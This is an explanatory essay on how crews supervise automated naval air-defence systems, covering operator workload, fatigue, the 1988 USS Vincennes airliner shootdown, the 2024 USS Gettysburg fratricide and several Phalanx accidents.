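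The 7 minutes also have to be divided when several targets arrive at once. On 9 January 2024, according to the Associated Press, the *Laboon*, other ships and carrier aircraft shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile in one attack. If the 18 drones had arrived together and one officer had to judge them all, 7 minutes would have allowed about 23 seconds for each. Several ships shared the work that day, so no officer faced quite that, but coordinating also takes time, because the ships have to agree which of them will shoot at what.

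### How busy is too busy?

Engineers measure a supervisor's workload by *utilisation*, the share of time the person spends on tasks. If an operator takes 20 seconds on average to check a track, and 1.5 new tracks arrive each minute, the operator is busy for 30 seconds of every minute, so utilisation is 50%.

Delays start well before utilisation reaches 100%, because tracks arrive at uneven intervals and some have to wait when several come at once. For one operator with random arrivals and checks of varying length, a standard queueing theory formula gives the average wait as the average checking time multiplied by U/(1 − U), where U is utilisation.

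| New tracks per minute | Utilisation | Average wait before the operator starts on a track |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 2.1 | 70% | 47 seconds |
| 2.7 | 90% | 180 seconds |

Between the second row and the third, the number of tracks rises by less than a third, but the wait almost quadruples. At 70%, an average wait takes up most of the 59 seconds that the slower missile allows. At 90%, that missile would have hit the ship before the operator looked at it. A good operator will look at the most urgent track first instead of working in order of arrival, which shortens the wait for a real missile. But the operator has to know which track is urgent, and often has to check the tracks to find that out.

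As a rule of thumb, planners often assume that supervisors perform well up to about 70% utilisation. The formula makes a limit near that plausible for tasks that can wait a minute, but it also suggests that no single limit suits every task. When only 11 seconds are available, even 50% is too high.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many missiles one person could supervise. They simulated a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves, while new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Cummings and colleagues show 13 or 14 results for each of the six combinations of missile number and target interval. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and had poorer situation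 awareness than with 8 or 12, and the time they spent on tasks reached saturation.

Performance dropped at 16 missiles even when new targets appeared half as often, so keeping track of many objects seems to be demanding even when few of them need action. Studies of air traffic controllers found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Treating 16 as a limit for an operations room would be a mistake, though, because the groups were small, the missiles were the participants' own, and a late decision lost them a target rather than a ship. Cummings and colleagues also call the results narrow in scope.

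A supervisor's attention can still be a limit when the machine acts on its own and the supervisor only has to object. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) modelled one person in charge of several drones. Earlier predictions had ignored the time a vehicle waits for its supervisor's attention. Including those waits cut the predicted number of vehicles a person could handle by up to 67%, mostly because supervisors had lost situation awareness and needed time to recover it. In a highly automated system where the person only had to step in for exceptions, the cut was still 36%, which would reduce a prediction of 11 vehicles to 7.

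An Aegis operator using Auto-Special mode has the same difficulty, because understanding a track well enough to veto an attack on it still takes just as long.

### Attention in a crowded operations room

Ten to 20 sailors are on watch in a US Navy operations room at any time, according to Ziezulewicz, who interviewed serving and retired officers. They typically wear headsets with a different voice circuit in each ear. Listening to the circuits and comparing what they hear strains the sailors, though a retired cruiser captain said a visitor would find the room calm.

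A former destroyer captain said that when an unknown track appears, the tactical action officer (TAO) selects it on the display, works out what it is, and then checks and queries it again, because a drone and a friendly jet on the same bearing can swap tracks. He said this is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and harder still with missiles and drones as well. If each check takes 20 seconds, one round of 15 aircraft takes 5 minutes. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 82 seconds to get from the horizon to the ship, so it could appear and hit between two checks of the same aircraft. For this reason, the team members divide the sky between them and spend much of their attention talking to each other.

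False tracks take up attention too. Sand and heat over the Red Sea can create a radar track that appears to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanishes. On the budget's assumptions, a real missile at that speed would leave people about 40 seconds to tell it from a false track. The former captain warned that crews drop false tracks so routinely that they could drop a real missile's track by mistake. Crews can reduce the number of false tracks by adjusting the radar for the local sand, temperature and atmosphere, but this is another job for the same people, and the adjustment has to be right for the ship's exact location.

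### Long watches and tired crews

Too little work also causes mistakes. Cummings and colleagues cite the Yerkes-Dodson law, a rule from early psychology that people perform best at moderate arousal and worse when underloaded or overloaded. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied underload for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. An operations room has conversation and other work to keep people awake, so performance may decline more slowly there than in Mackworth's laboratory.

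The Red Sea deployments combined intense action with long waits. Early in her deployment, the *Carney* shot down 15 drones and 4 cruise missiles in 10 hours, according to the U.S. Navy. That averages one target about every half hour, but targets come in bunches, so the peak workload was higher. Over the whole deployment of nearly eight months, she had 51 engagements, or about two a month for each of three watch teams if divided evenly. The rest of the time, the teams had to stay alert because an attack could come on any watch. The frigate USS *Stark* was attacked in 1987 on a patrol when her crew did not expect to be a target. Cummings and colleagues add that people who go from long inactivity to sudden action need time to reorient themselves, and the time available to respond to an attack leaves none for that.

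Captain David Wroe, who oversaw the destroyers, told the Associated Press that the threat was there "every single watch" and that some ships had faced it for more than seven months. CBS News reported that the carrier *Eisenhower* and its escorts spent almost eight months at this pace with one brief port call.

The watch schedule affects how well people sleep between watches. If three teams rotate with five hours on watch and ten off, the cycle lasts 15 hours. A sailor who starts at midnight starts next at 15:00, then at 06:00, then at 21:00, and has to sleep at a different time every day. It takes five days to return to a midnight start. With four hours on and eight off, each team still stands watch a third of the time, but the cycle lasts 12 hours, so each sailor can sleep at the same time every day. This schedule fits the body's daily rhythm much better. Neither schedule guarantees enough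 sleep, because sailors also have to fit maintenance, training and drills into their hours off watch.

Exhaustion has contributed to disasters on US warships, though the clearest cases involve navigation rather than air defence. In 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships and 17 sailors died. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators found that the crews were badly trained, severely overworked and regularly short of sleep. Sailors in the operations room live on the same ship and work similar schedules, so there is no obvious reason why they would be better rested.

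Crew shortages make it worse, because the sailors aboard have to cover the missing sailors' work. A senior Navy official told reporters that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled, according to Breaking Defense. He also said that commanders do not certify ships for deployment unless they have the people they need. Both statements can be true, since a navy can fill ships that are about to sail by taking sailors from others. These transfers can disrupt air-defence teams. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it would be "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training through to deployment. A team has 11 seconds to deal with a fast missile, and a new member who knows the equipment well may still need a few extra seconds to understand what a colleague means.

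### When can a crew approve, veto or only prepare?

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, recommends matching the level of automation to the time available. People should weigh the options when they have time, and a more automatic mode may be necessary when they do not. Applying this advice to the round numbers used here gives the following limits.

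| Situation | Time for people | Most control a crew can expect |
|---|---|---|
| One drone at 50 m/s | 7 minutes | Approve the shot after questioning and manoeuvring |
| 18 such drones at once, one officer | 23 seconds each | Approve shots if others have sorted the tracks, otherwise veto |
| One sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s | 59 seconds | Approve the shot |
| One sea-skimming missile at 900 m/s | 11 seconds | Veto, if somebody is already watching the track |
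| Missile one nautical mile away | 2 to 6 seconds | None beyond the settings made beforehand |

These are upper limits for a rested team that notices the track at once. An operator who gets to the track 20 seconds late because of other tracks can still approve a shot at the slower sea-skimming missile, but can no longer veto a shot at the faster one.

The advice is hard to follow because changing the mode also takes time and attention. A crew that waits until a 900-metre-per-second missile appears will switch to Auto-Special too late. A cautious captain will therefore switch early and may leave the automatic mode on for hours, during which it also applies to slower tracks that the crew had time to judge. Designers have proposed automation that adjusts itself to the operator's workload, but the system would then determine when the operator loses the right to approve its actions.

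The crew can partly solve this problem with doctrine statements that reserve automatic fire for tracks that first appear close, low and fast, and require approval for everything else. An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres comes over the radar horizon more than 400 kilometres away and, at 250 metres per second, takes almost half an hour to arrive, so the argument for automatic fire against sea-skimming missiles does not apply to it. As with the invented rule, the difficult case is an airliner that has just taken off. If the runway is 60 kilometres away and the aircraft averages 150 metres per second, the crew has less than 7 minutes to recognise it.

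## Why did the crew of USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* had about seven minutes to recognise an airliner that had just taken off. They mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from two officers who outranked him. Aegis had recorded its tracks and many of the operators' button presses, so Fogarty could compare what the crew said they had seen with the recorded data.

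The record is incomplete. Analysts could not recover what Captain Will Rogers, his tactical action officer and his chief air-warfare adviser did at their consoles, including which figures they called up. Censors removed most names and some of the ship's doctrine statements. Fogarty also came from the staff of US Central Command, which oversaw the ships he was investigating.

In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an American diplomat recalled that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, had jurisdiction in such cases. Iran gave ICAO a technical report, which Fogarty used to establish how the flight departed. The Iranian report and the American recording show the same transponder code for the airliner, so the code is one of the best-supported facts in the case.

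### Seven minutes

Early that morning (all times are GMT) the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* saw armed Iranian boats near merchant ships. At 06:15 the *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that boats had fired on it. The two warships closed in and opened fire at 06:43. The *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

At 06:47, 27 minutes late, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The *Vincennes*'s radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran. The identification supervisor looked at an airline timetable.

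Between 06:49 and 06:50, the crew began to warn the aircraft by radio. The identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had given an IFF reply used by Iranian F-14 fighters, and another operator tagged it as an F-14 on the large screens. At about the same time, a round jammed in the ship's forward gun.

**At 06:51**, the crew of the *Vincennes* told the task force commander that they would engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn it first. An officer jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

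**06:52.** The aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it.

At 06:53, the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, gave the last warning on the civil distress frequency. In the same minute, the tactical information coordinator on the *Vincennes* began to report that the aircraft was descending.

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, 8 miles from the ship.

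The warnings had little chance of working. Five went out on a military frequency, which the Navy's briefing for arriving ships had said commercial aircraft wouldn't answer. Four went out on the civil distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The warnings were also ambiguous, because they addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by course, speed and height or position, and each pilot had to work out whether that meant him. The last warning apparently included a transponder code, which a pilot could have compared with his own, but it came less than a minute before Rogers turned the key.

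### What the system recorded and what the crew reported

That evening the *Vincennes* sent a report giving the aircraft's details at a range of 9 miles. The table compares this report with the recording for the last 20 seconds before the missiles hit.

| | System recorded | Crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 to 13,500 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
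| Course | About 210 degrees | 185 degrees |
| Military IFF reply (Mode II) | None at any time | 1100, the F-14 code |
| General IFF reply (Mode III) | 6760 | 6675 |

The first public account repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour (445 knots is 512 miles per hour) outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His statements about the dive, the speed and the corridor all conflicted with the recording.

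### The wrong IFF reply

Military and civil aircraft both answer Mode III queries, but Mode II is military, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus that could answer it. Fogarty attributed the false reply to the distance setting on a separate box that the identification supervisor used to send queries. The box received replies from the chosen distance, and the setting did not change as the aircraft moved. The supervisor selected the airliner over the runway and did not adjust the setting for almost 90 seconds. At 300 knots the airliner would have flown 7.5 miles in that time, while the box was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas.

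A military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, because a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual. This is consistent with the recording, which shows only Mode III replies attached to the airliner's track. But nobody has established which aircraft answered.

The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after hearing the report that it was an F-14. He received only a Mode III reply but still described the aircraft to other ships as an F-14.

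Crowe argued that the false IFF reply was not critical, because the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" without it and an attacker can send a civil code. That is true of the IFF evidence by itself, but the F-14 label affected other people's decisions. The task force commander, who had no live data to check it against, gave it as one of his reasons for agreeing to the engagement.

### The changed track number

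The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* reported it as 4131. The *Vincennes*'s computers correctly merged the two tracks and kept the number 4131. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* gave the number 4474 to a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. After that, anyone on the *Vincennes* who called up 4474 would have seen the friendly aircraft's details.

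One operator called up track 4474, the distant aircraft, for five seconds at 06:52. It was flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. This may be a coincidence, and Fogarty's report doesn't connect the two figures. The report rules out a mix-up because no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once, but somebody may still have read the details of 4474 by mistake.

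The reused number can't explain the F-14 label, because the crew had applied that label a minute before the number was reused. It also does little to explain the reported descent, because the coordinator who reported the descent remembered that the number had changed.

### A height without a trend

The large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers showed where each aircraft was and where it was going, but not its height. An officer had to find that on a smaller readout at his console. The readout gave only the current height, so he had to remember the previous figure to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

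The system recorded Flight 655 at 7,000 feet at a range of 29 miles, 9,200 feet at 22 miles, 11,230 feet at 16 miles and 12,370 feet at 12 miles. Two glances a minute apart would have shown that it was climbing. The display therefore helps to explain why busy officers relied on spoken reports, but not why the coordinator, who had a readout, reported the opposite of what it showed.

Fogarty suggested that he might have confused height with range, or called out ranges that others took for heights. From 11 miles he reported at every mile, and "eleven, ten, nine" could easily sound like an aircraft dropping through 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. This doesn't explain why another operator remembered a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles.

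Some of these memories were probably wrong. Several men recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that height about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell toward the sea.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still attack. The timing partly supports both views. Rogers announced that he intended to engage before the coordinator reported any descent. But he then held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he heard the reports in the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to shoot.

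### Expecting an attack

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed that the crew experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced that a certain event is happening will unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, intelligence officers had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west also seemed well placed to guide an attacker. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS *Stark* the year before.

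This expectation made ambiguous details look threatening. The airliner was well inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.35 miles from its centre. But one large screen showed the airway as a single line, and Rogers believed airliners normally kept to the middle. Even the lack of radar emissions was consistent with an attack, because an F-14 can attack with its radar off.

Scenario fulfilment explains the coordinator's behaviour after his second IFF query well, but it is harder to test than the other explanations because almost any misreading can look like a distortion in hindsight. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty's report says only that distortion may have played a major role.

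### Noise, stress and a rearranged team

The ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots to bring the working gun to bear. Books and equipment fell from the consoles while the guns fired. So many people were using one internal voice circuit that it deteriorated, and the team had to switch to another.

Before firing, the missile systems supervisor had to request a radar beam on the target, and the anti-air warfare coordinator had to authorise it. The recording shows that the supervisor pressed his button more than 20 times in about two minutes while the coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong ones. Possible reasons include stress and the inexperience of the coordinator, who had qualified for the post only through on-the-job training.

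Rogers had rearranged the team for the Gulf, moving his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside his own to oversee the air picture for the whole group. The officer also had to speak for the ship on the radio to the task force commander. Fogarty found that doing both jobs had made it harder for the officer to assess the aircraft independently, and Crist added that the change had removed a second check on reports. The tactical information coordinator thought the man who took over the officer's old post was weak, and took the lead himself.

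When the descent reports came, the trusted officer passed them to Rogers without looking at the readout in front of him. He later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Stress may have made this worse, but the team's structure also encouraged it. A 1992 thesis described in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* examines such organisational and contextual factors as causes, whereas other studies had focused on stress.

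### What the crew of USS Sides concluded

The *Sides* tracked the same aircraft with her own sensors. Her operators saw it climb and read a Mode III code close to the correct one. Two of them concluded that it was a regular Iranian airline flight and said they had told their tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing it. Her captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the aircraft was no threat, and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol aircraft.

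So a crew with much the same intelligence warnings could read the data correctly at the time. But the comparison counts less against the *Vincennes* because the *Sides* was not fighting the boats and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Its captain also seems to have judged that an F-14 would be harmless, not that the aircraft was an airliner. His reasons included the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of emissions and how Iranian aircraft had behaved before.

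His operators' better answer also didn't reach the *Vincennes*. Rogers had tactical control of the *Sides* by then, but the timeline contains no message from that ship telling him that the aircraft might be civilian.

### Did Aegis work?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* and other accounts of the leaked findings blamed the operators. The Pentagon punished nobody. Crist had censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn.

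Critics answer that the design failed because it hid the climb from the people who needed to see it. Bode and Watts argue more broadly that operators of air defence systems are unintentionally "set up to fail". Crowe himself supplied some of the critics' best evidence. After visiting a mock-up, he wrote that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and he wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Carlucci announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and researchers later studied how such displays could help crews notice errors.

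Fogarty and the critics are judging different things. Fogarty was right that the radar and computers tracked the airliner accurately. The critics have the stronger case if the system includes the screens and the person reading them. Even a better screen might not have saved the airliner, since the trusted officer had the correct altitude in front of him and didn't look at it.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. The recording confirms that it was ascending, but Fogarty's investigation does not support the claim that Aegis identified it as civilian. Crowe said the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system held a Mode III code, which a fighter could also send, and the label "F-14", which the crew had entered.

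### Which conditions for supervision failed?

Rogers clearly lacked an accurate picture, the first of the four conditions for effective supervision. He believed that a descending fighter was about to attack, although his ship's computers had recorded a steady climb and no military IFF reply.

Rogers knew of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, but he had less than one minute to make the final decision, and the boats took most of his attention. Someone else on the team still had time to read the aircraft's altitude twice.

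Rogers had a working means of stopping the engagement, since no missile would have left the ship if he had not turned the key. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but under a hold-fire order, and it played no part.

Rogers also had the authority to stop the engagement, and he had shown at 20 miles that he was willing to wait. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial could only advise him, and the timeline does not show the officer mentioning it again after Rogers raised his hand.

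## Why have warships fired on their own side?

Late on 21 December 2024 (all times here are GMT), the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on USS *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier it was protecting. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew of two ejected and survived. The other barely missed. A warship's own fighters ought to be much easier to recognise than the foreign airliner that the crew of the *Vincennes* misjudged. The airliner had no military transponder, whereas the fighters answer encrypted IFF queries and report their positions over Link 16.

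The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion among the carrier's escorts and staff, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague or superior seems to be wrong. Censors removed names, punishments and many of the conclusions from the 152-page investigation, which Breaking Defense called the most heavily redacted of the four reports released that day. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the night from the redacted text. Its timeline is detailed, but it misdates the report's release and lists one event out of order.

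### The night of 21 December

The *Truman* and its escorts, a carrier strike group, had entered the Red Sea a week earlier. That evening the carrier's jets made the group's first attack on Houthi positions in Yemen, and the Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. The group shot down two missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. By 21:51 the jets that had bombed Yemen were back on the carrier, but some defensive fighters, refuelling aircraft and an E-2D radar aircraft were still flying.

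At 23:23 the *Gettysburg* detected two approaching tracks. Captain Justin Hodges, his TAO and the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator were involved in the response. At 23:24 the crew announced by radio that they were engaging a track with "birds" (missiles), and launched a Standard Missile-2 (SM-2) in what they took to be self-defence. About 40 seconds later they launched another at the second track.

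The leading jet, a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker, was passing through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's controllers. Its crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the other jet, 5 nautical miles behind (one minute at that speed), saw the explosion and then the next launch. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how their pilot lit the afterburners and considered ejecting. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

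The *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. They endangered their own helicopter by launching the first missile without warning its pilots, who were approaching the cruiser's deck wearing night-vision goggles. The flash washed out the goggles, and the helicopter was still close when the second missile launched.

Published accounts disagree about how many jets were involved and what they were doing. The military's first statement mentioned only one jet and said that it had been flying off the carrier. A source later told Fox News that two jets had been lining up to land, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* says the jets were returning from airstrikes. The Navy told TWZ that the lost jet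 had been on a refuelling mission, which fits Shukla's timeline better.

The second missile is more likely to have missed because of luck and the pilot's flying than because somebody on the cruiser stopped it. According to Air Force Times, the jet's crew told investigators that they watched the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it went by, then saw it explode in the water. The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated" before impact, which could mean that somebody on the cruiser stopped it, but no other account mentions an order to do so.

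### Why the jets looked like missiles

The *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment had been failing for some time. In the week before the accident, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven faults a day in Mode 5, the encrypted military reply. There were five more in the last five hours, about twice the usual rate, and the crew reset the equipment without reporting the failures up the chain of command. Shukla notes that this broke the strike group's standing orders, which required working IFF, and that staff on the carrier did not know about the problem. Sailors said that old replies lingered on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and some replies failed to match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft.

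While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the operations room. The Washington Times reports that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF fault and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a fault in a ship's IFF equipment could matter. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. A missile never answers an IFF query, and a friendly jet fails to answer one time in a hundred when all the equipment works. A track that doesn't answer is then about 99% likely to be a missile. If the ship's equipment is losing half of all replies, that probability falls to about two-thirds. An operator who knows about the fault should look for other evidence, but one who doesn't will be nearly certain that the track is a missile.

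The crew also falsely believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If they therefore put the chance of a friendly jet at 1% before sending any IFF query, an operator who got no reply would have had reason to think a missile more than 99% likely, even knowing that half the replies were missing. Telling the new watch about the IFF fault might not have saved the tanker unless somebody had also told them that jets were still in the air.

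It is less clear why the crew believed this. The bombers had landed by 21:51, and somebody may have heard "all strike aircraft" as "all aircraft". The group had also changed its plan during the evening, reassigning strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles. Hodges told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Air Force Times also reports that some radio messages went unacknowledged as aircraft returned.

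Link 16 should have corrected both errors, since each aircraft on the network regularly broadcasts its position and identity. The *Gettysburg* lost the link from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. It was apparently working again when the jets approached, but it had performed poorly for weeks, and the investigation also lists a fault involving those position and identity messages. The new watch expected Link 16 and IFF to work and took the absence of friendly aircraft on the display as evidence that none were there.

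The radar picture was incomplete too. The cruiser had reduced the coverage of its SPY-1 radar so that the helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D overhead was also having radar trouble. These problems may help explain why the crew thought of missiles in particular. A jet emerging from a gap in radar coverage can appear suddenly, as a sea-skimming missile does when it comes over the horizon. A doctrine statement that allowed automatic fire only against tracks first seen low and close could lead to the same mistake, unless its speed condition excluded jets slowing down to land.

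The jets' speed and height should have raised doubts that they were missiles. The Houthi cruise missile described earlier flies at about 594 knots, nearly twice the tanker's speed, and a sea-skimming missile does not approach at 2,000 or 5,000 feet. Public accounts do not include the speed and height that the crew read before firing. The investigators concluded that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly. They also thought that physical and psychological strain might have made it harder for the team to understand what was happening, and Business Insider reports that fatigue may have contributed.

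A crew that had worked with the carrier for months might have expected tankers to land last. The *Gettysburg* had rejoined the group only three days earlier and had operated with it on just seven of the 45 days before the accident. A strike group official told investigators that they had never trained together at sea for more than two days at a time, which was too short to try something, see it fail and try again. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team attending the briefing for the attack on Yemen. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters should hand targets over to ships.

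Shukla traces this to how the group divided its work. An officer on the *Truman* controlled the defensive fighters, while the *Gettysburg* controlled missile defence, so each could act without knowing what the other was doing. He argues that one authority should control both. That would help coordination, but a single commander would still have depended on the *Gettysburg* to report its faulty IFF.

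### Who decided to fire?

A person made the decision to fire. Three people took part in it, the crew announced it by radio, and investigators judged it as the captain's choice. Public accounts do not establish which automated modes were active, whether an operator or an identification doctrine labelled the jets "unknown", or how an unknown contact came to be labelled an anti-ship cruise missile. If an active rule supplied either label, Hodges's order relied partly on automated judgement. If the ship was using Auto SM, the system may also have recommended the shots. Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, a criticism that would be fair whichever modes were active.

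Hodges did not need permission from the carrier. The group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander announces an action and carries it out unless a superior forbids it. The admiral's staff therefore supervised the *Gettysburg* much as an operator supervises Auto-Special, where the engagement continues unless the operator stops it.

At 23:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer who monitors the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after it was first reported. TWZ writes that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so others may have tried to intervene.

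According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That standard is demanding, because only about 40 seconds separated the launches and the evidence of a mistake was just arriving. The failure to order hold-fire during the rest of the five minutes is harder to excuse. Such an order might have spared the second crew even after launch, since most versions of the SM-2 need the ship's radio beam to home on a target. The staff also did not know that the danger was over, because at least one more friendly aircraft was nearby.

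Shukla thinks command by negation suits a group whose systems all work and whose picture is clear, and that the *Gettysburg*'s known faults called for tighter control. But against a real cruise missile, a crew might have 59 seconds to act, and asking another ship for permission would use up some of them. A narrower rule could have required approval only for shots into the area where jets line up to land. Friendly aircraft are certain to appear there, but a missile could follow them in.

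### The captain, the crew and the software

The investigators judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) They called it wrong given all the information available to him, but also wrote that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

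These findings are compatible if "available" means somebody on the ship or in the group had the information. The carrier's controllers knew two jets were landing, and sailors on the *Gettysburg* had been resetting the IFF all evening. The published accounts do not mention anyone telling Hodges either fact in the last two minutes. The case against him is stronger over a longer period, because a captain is responsible for his ship's equipment and for how his watch teams hand over. The investigation concluded that he could have understood and reduced both the technical faults and the crew's lack of proficiency.

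Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that poor equipment and limited proficiency had created in the group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. Both may be right, since navies also use "relieve" for a routine change of command. The Navy says it took action against those involved but will not say what it did.

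The investigation also led to the discovery that other ships had the IFF problem. A senior officer told reporters that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, including some unrelated to IFF, and had started 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software repairs were under way, so some ships were probably still waiting for them a year after the accident. In the meantime, according to Shukla, the group had flown much less and tightened its missile-defence procedures.

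More than 30 American warships had fought in the campaign by then. If many had the same software fault, the fault alone cannot explain the shootdown, because only the *Gettysburg* is known to have shot down a friendly jet. The fault led to a shootdown on a ship whose new watch did not know about it and believed that no friendly aircraft were in the air.

### Wrong objects, wrong pictures and late vetoes

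Warships can fire on their own side because a machine selects the wrong object, because people misjudge the situation, or because a veto comes too late. Three accidents with the Phalanx gun were mainly of the first kind. The usual accounts of these accidents are brief, and the causes are less certain than in the *Gettysburg* incident.

In October 1989 the amphibious ship USS *El Paso* was practising against a target drone. Its Phalanx hit the drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In June 1996 an American A-6 aircraft was towing a practice target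 for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* when the destroyer's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members survived.

Phalanx does not use IFF, so a faulty transponder could not have caused these mistakes. People contributed by letting the gun fire while a friendly ship or aircraft was in the way. An inquiry into the A-6 accident reportedly found that the *Yūgiri*'s gunnery officer had ordered firing before the aircraft was clear. Bullets that miss also travel well beyond the distance at which the gun can reliably hit a missile.

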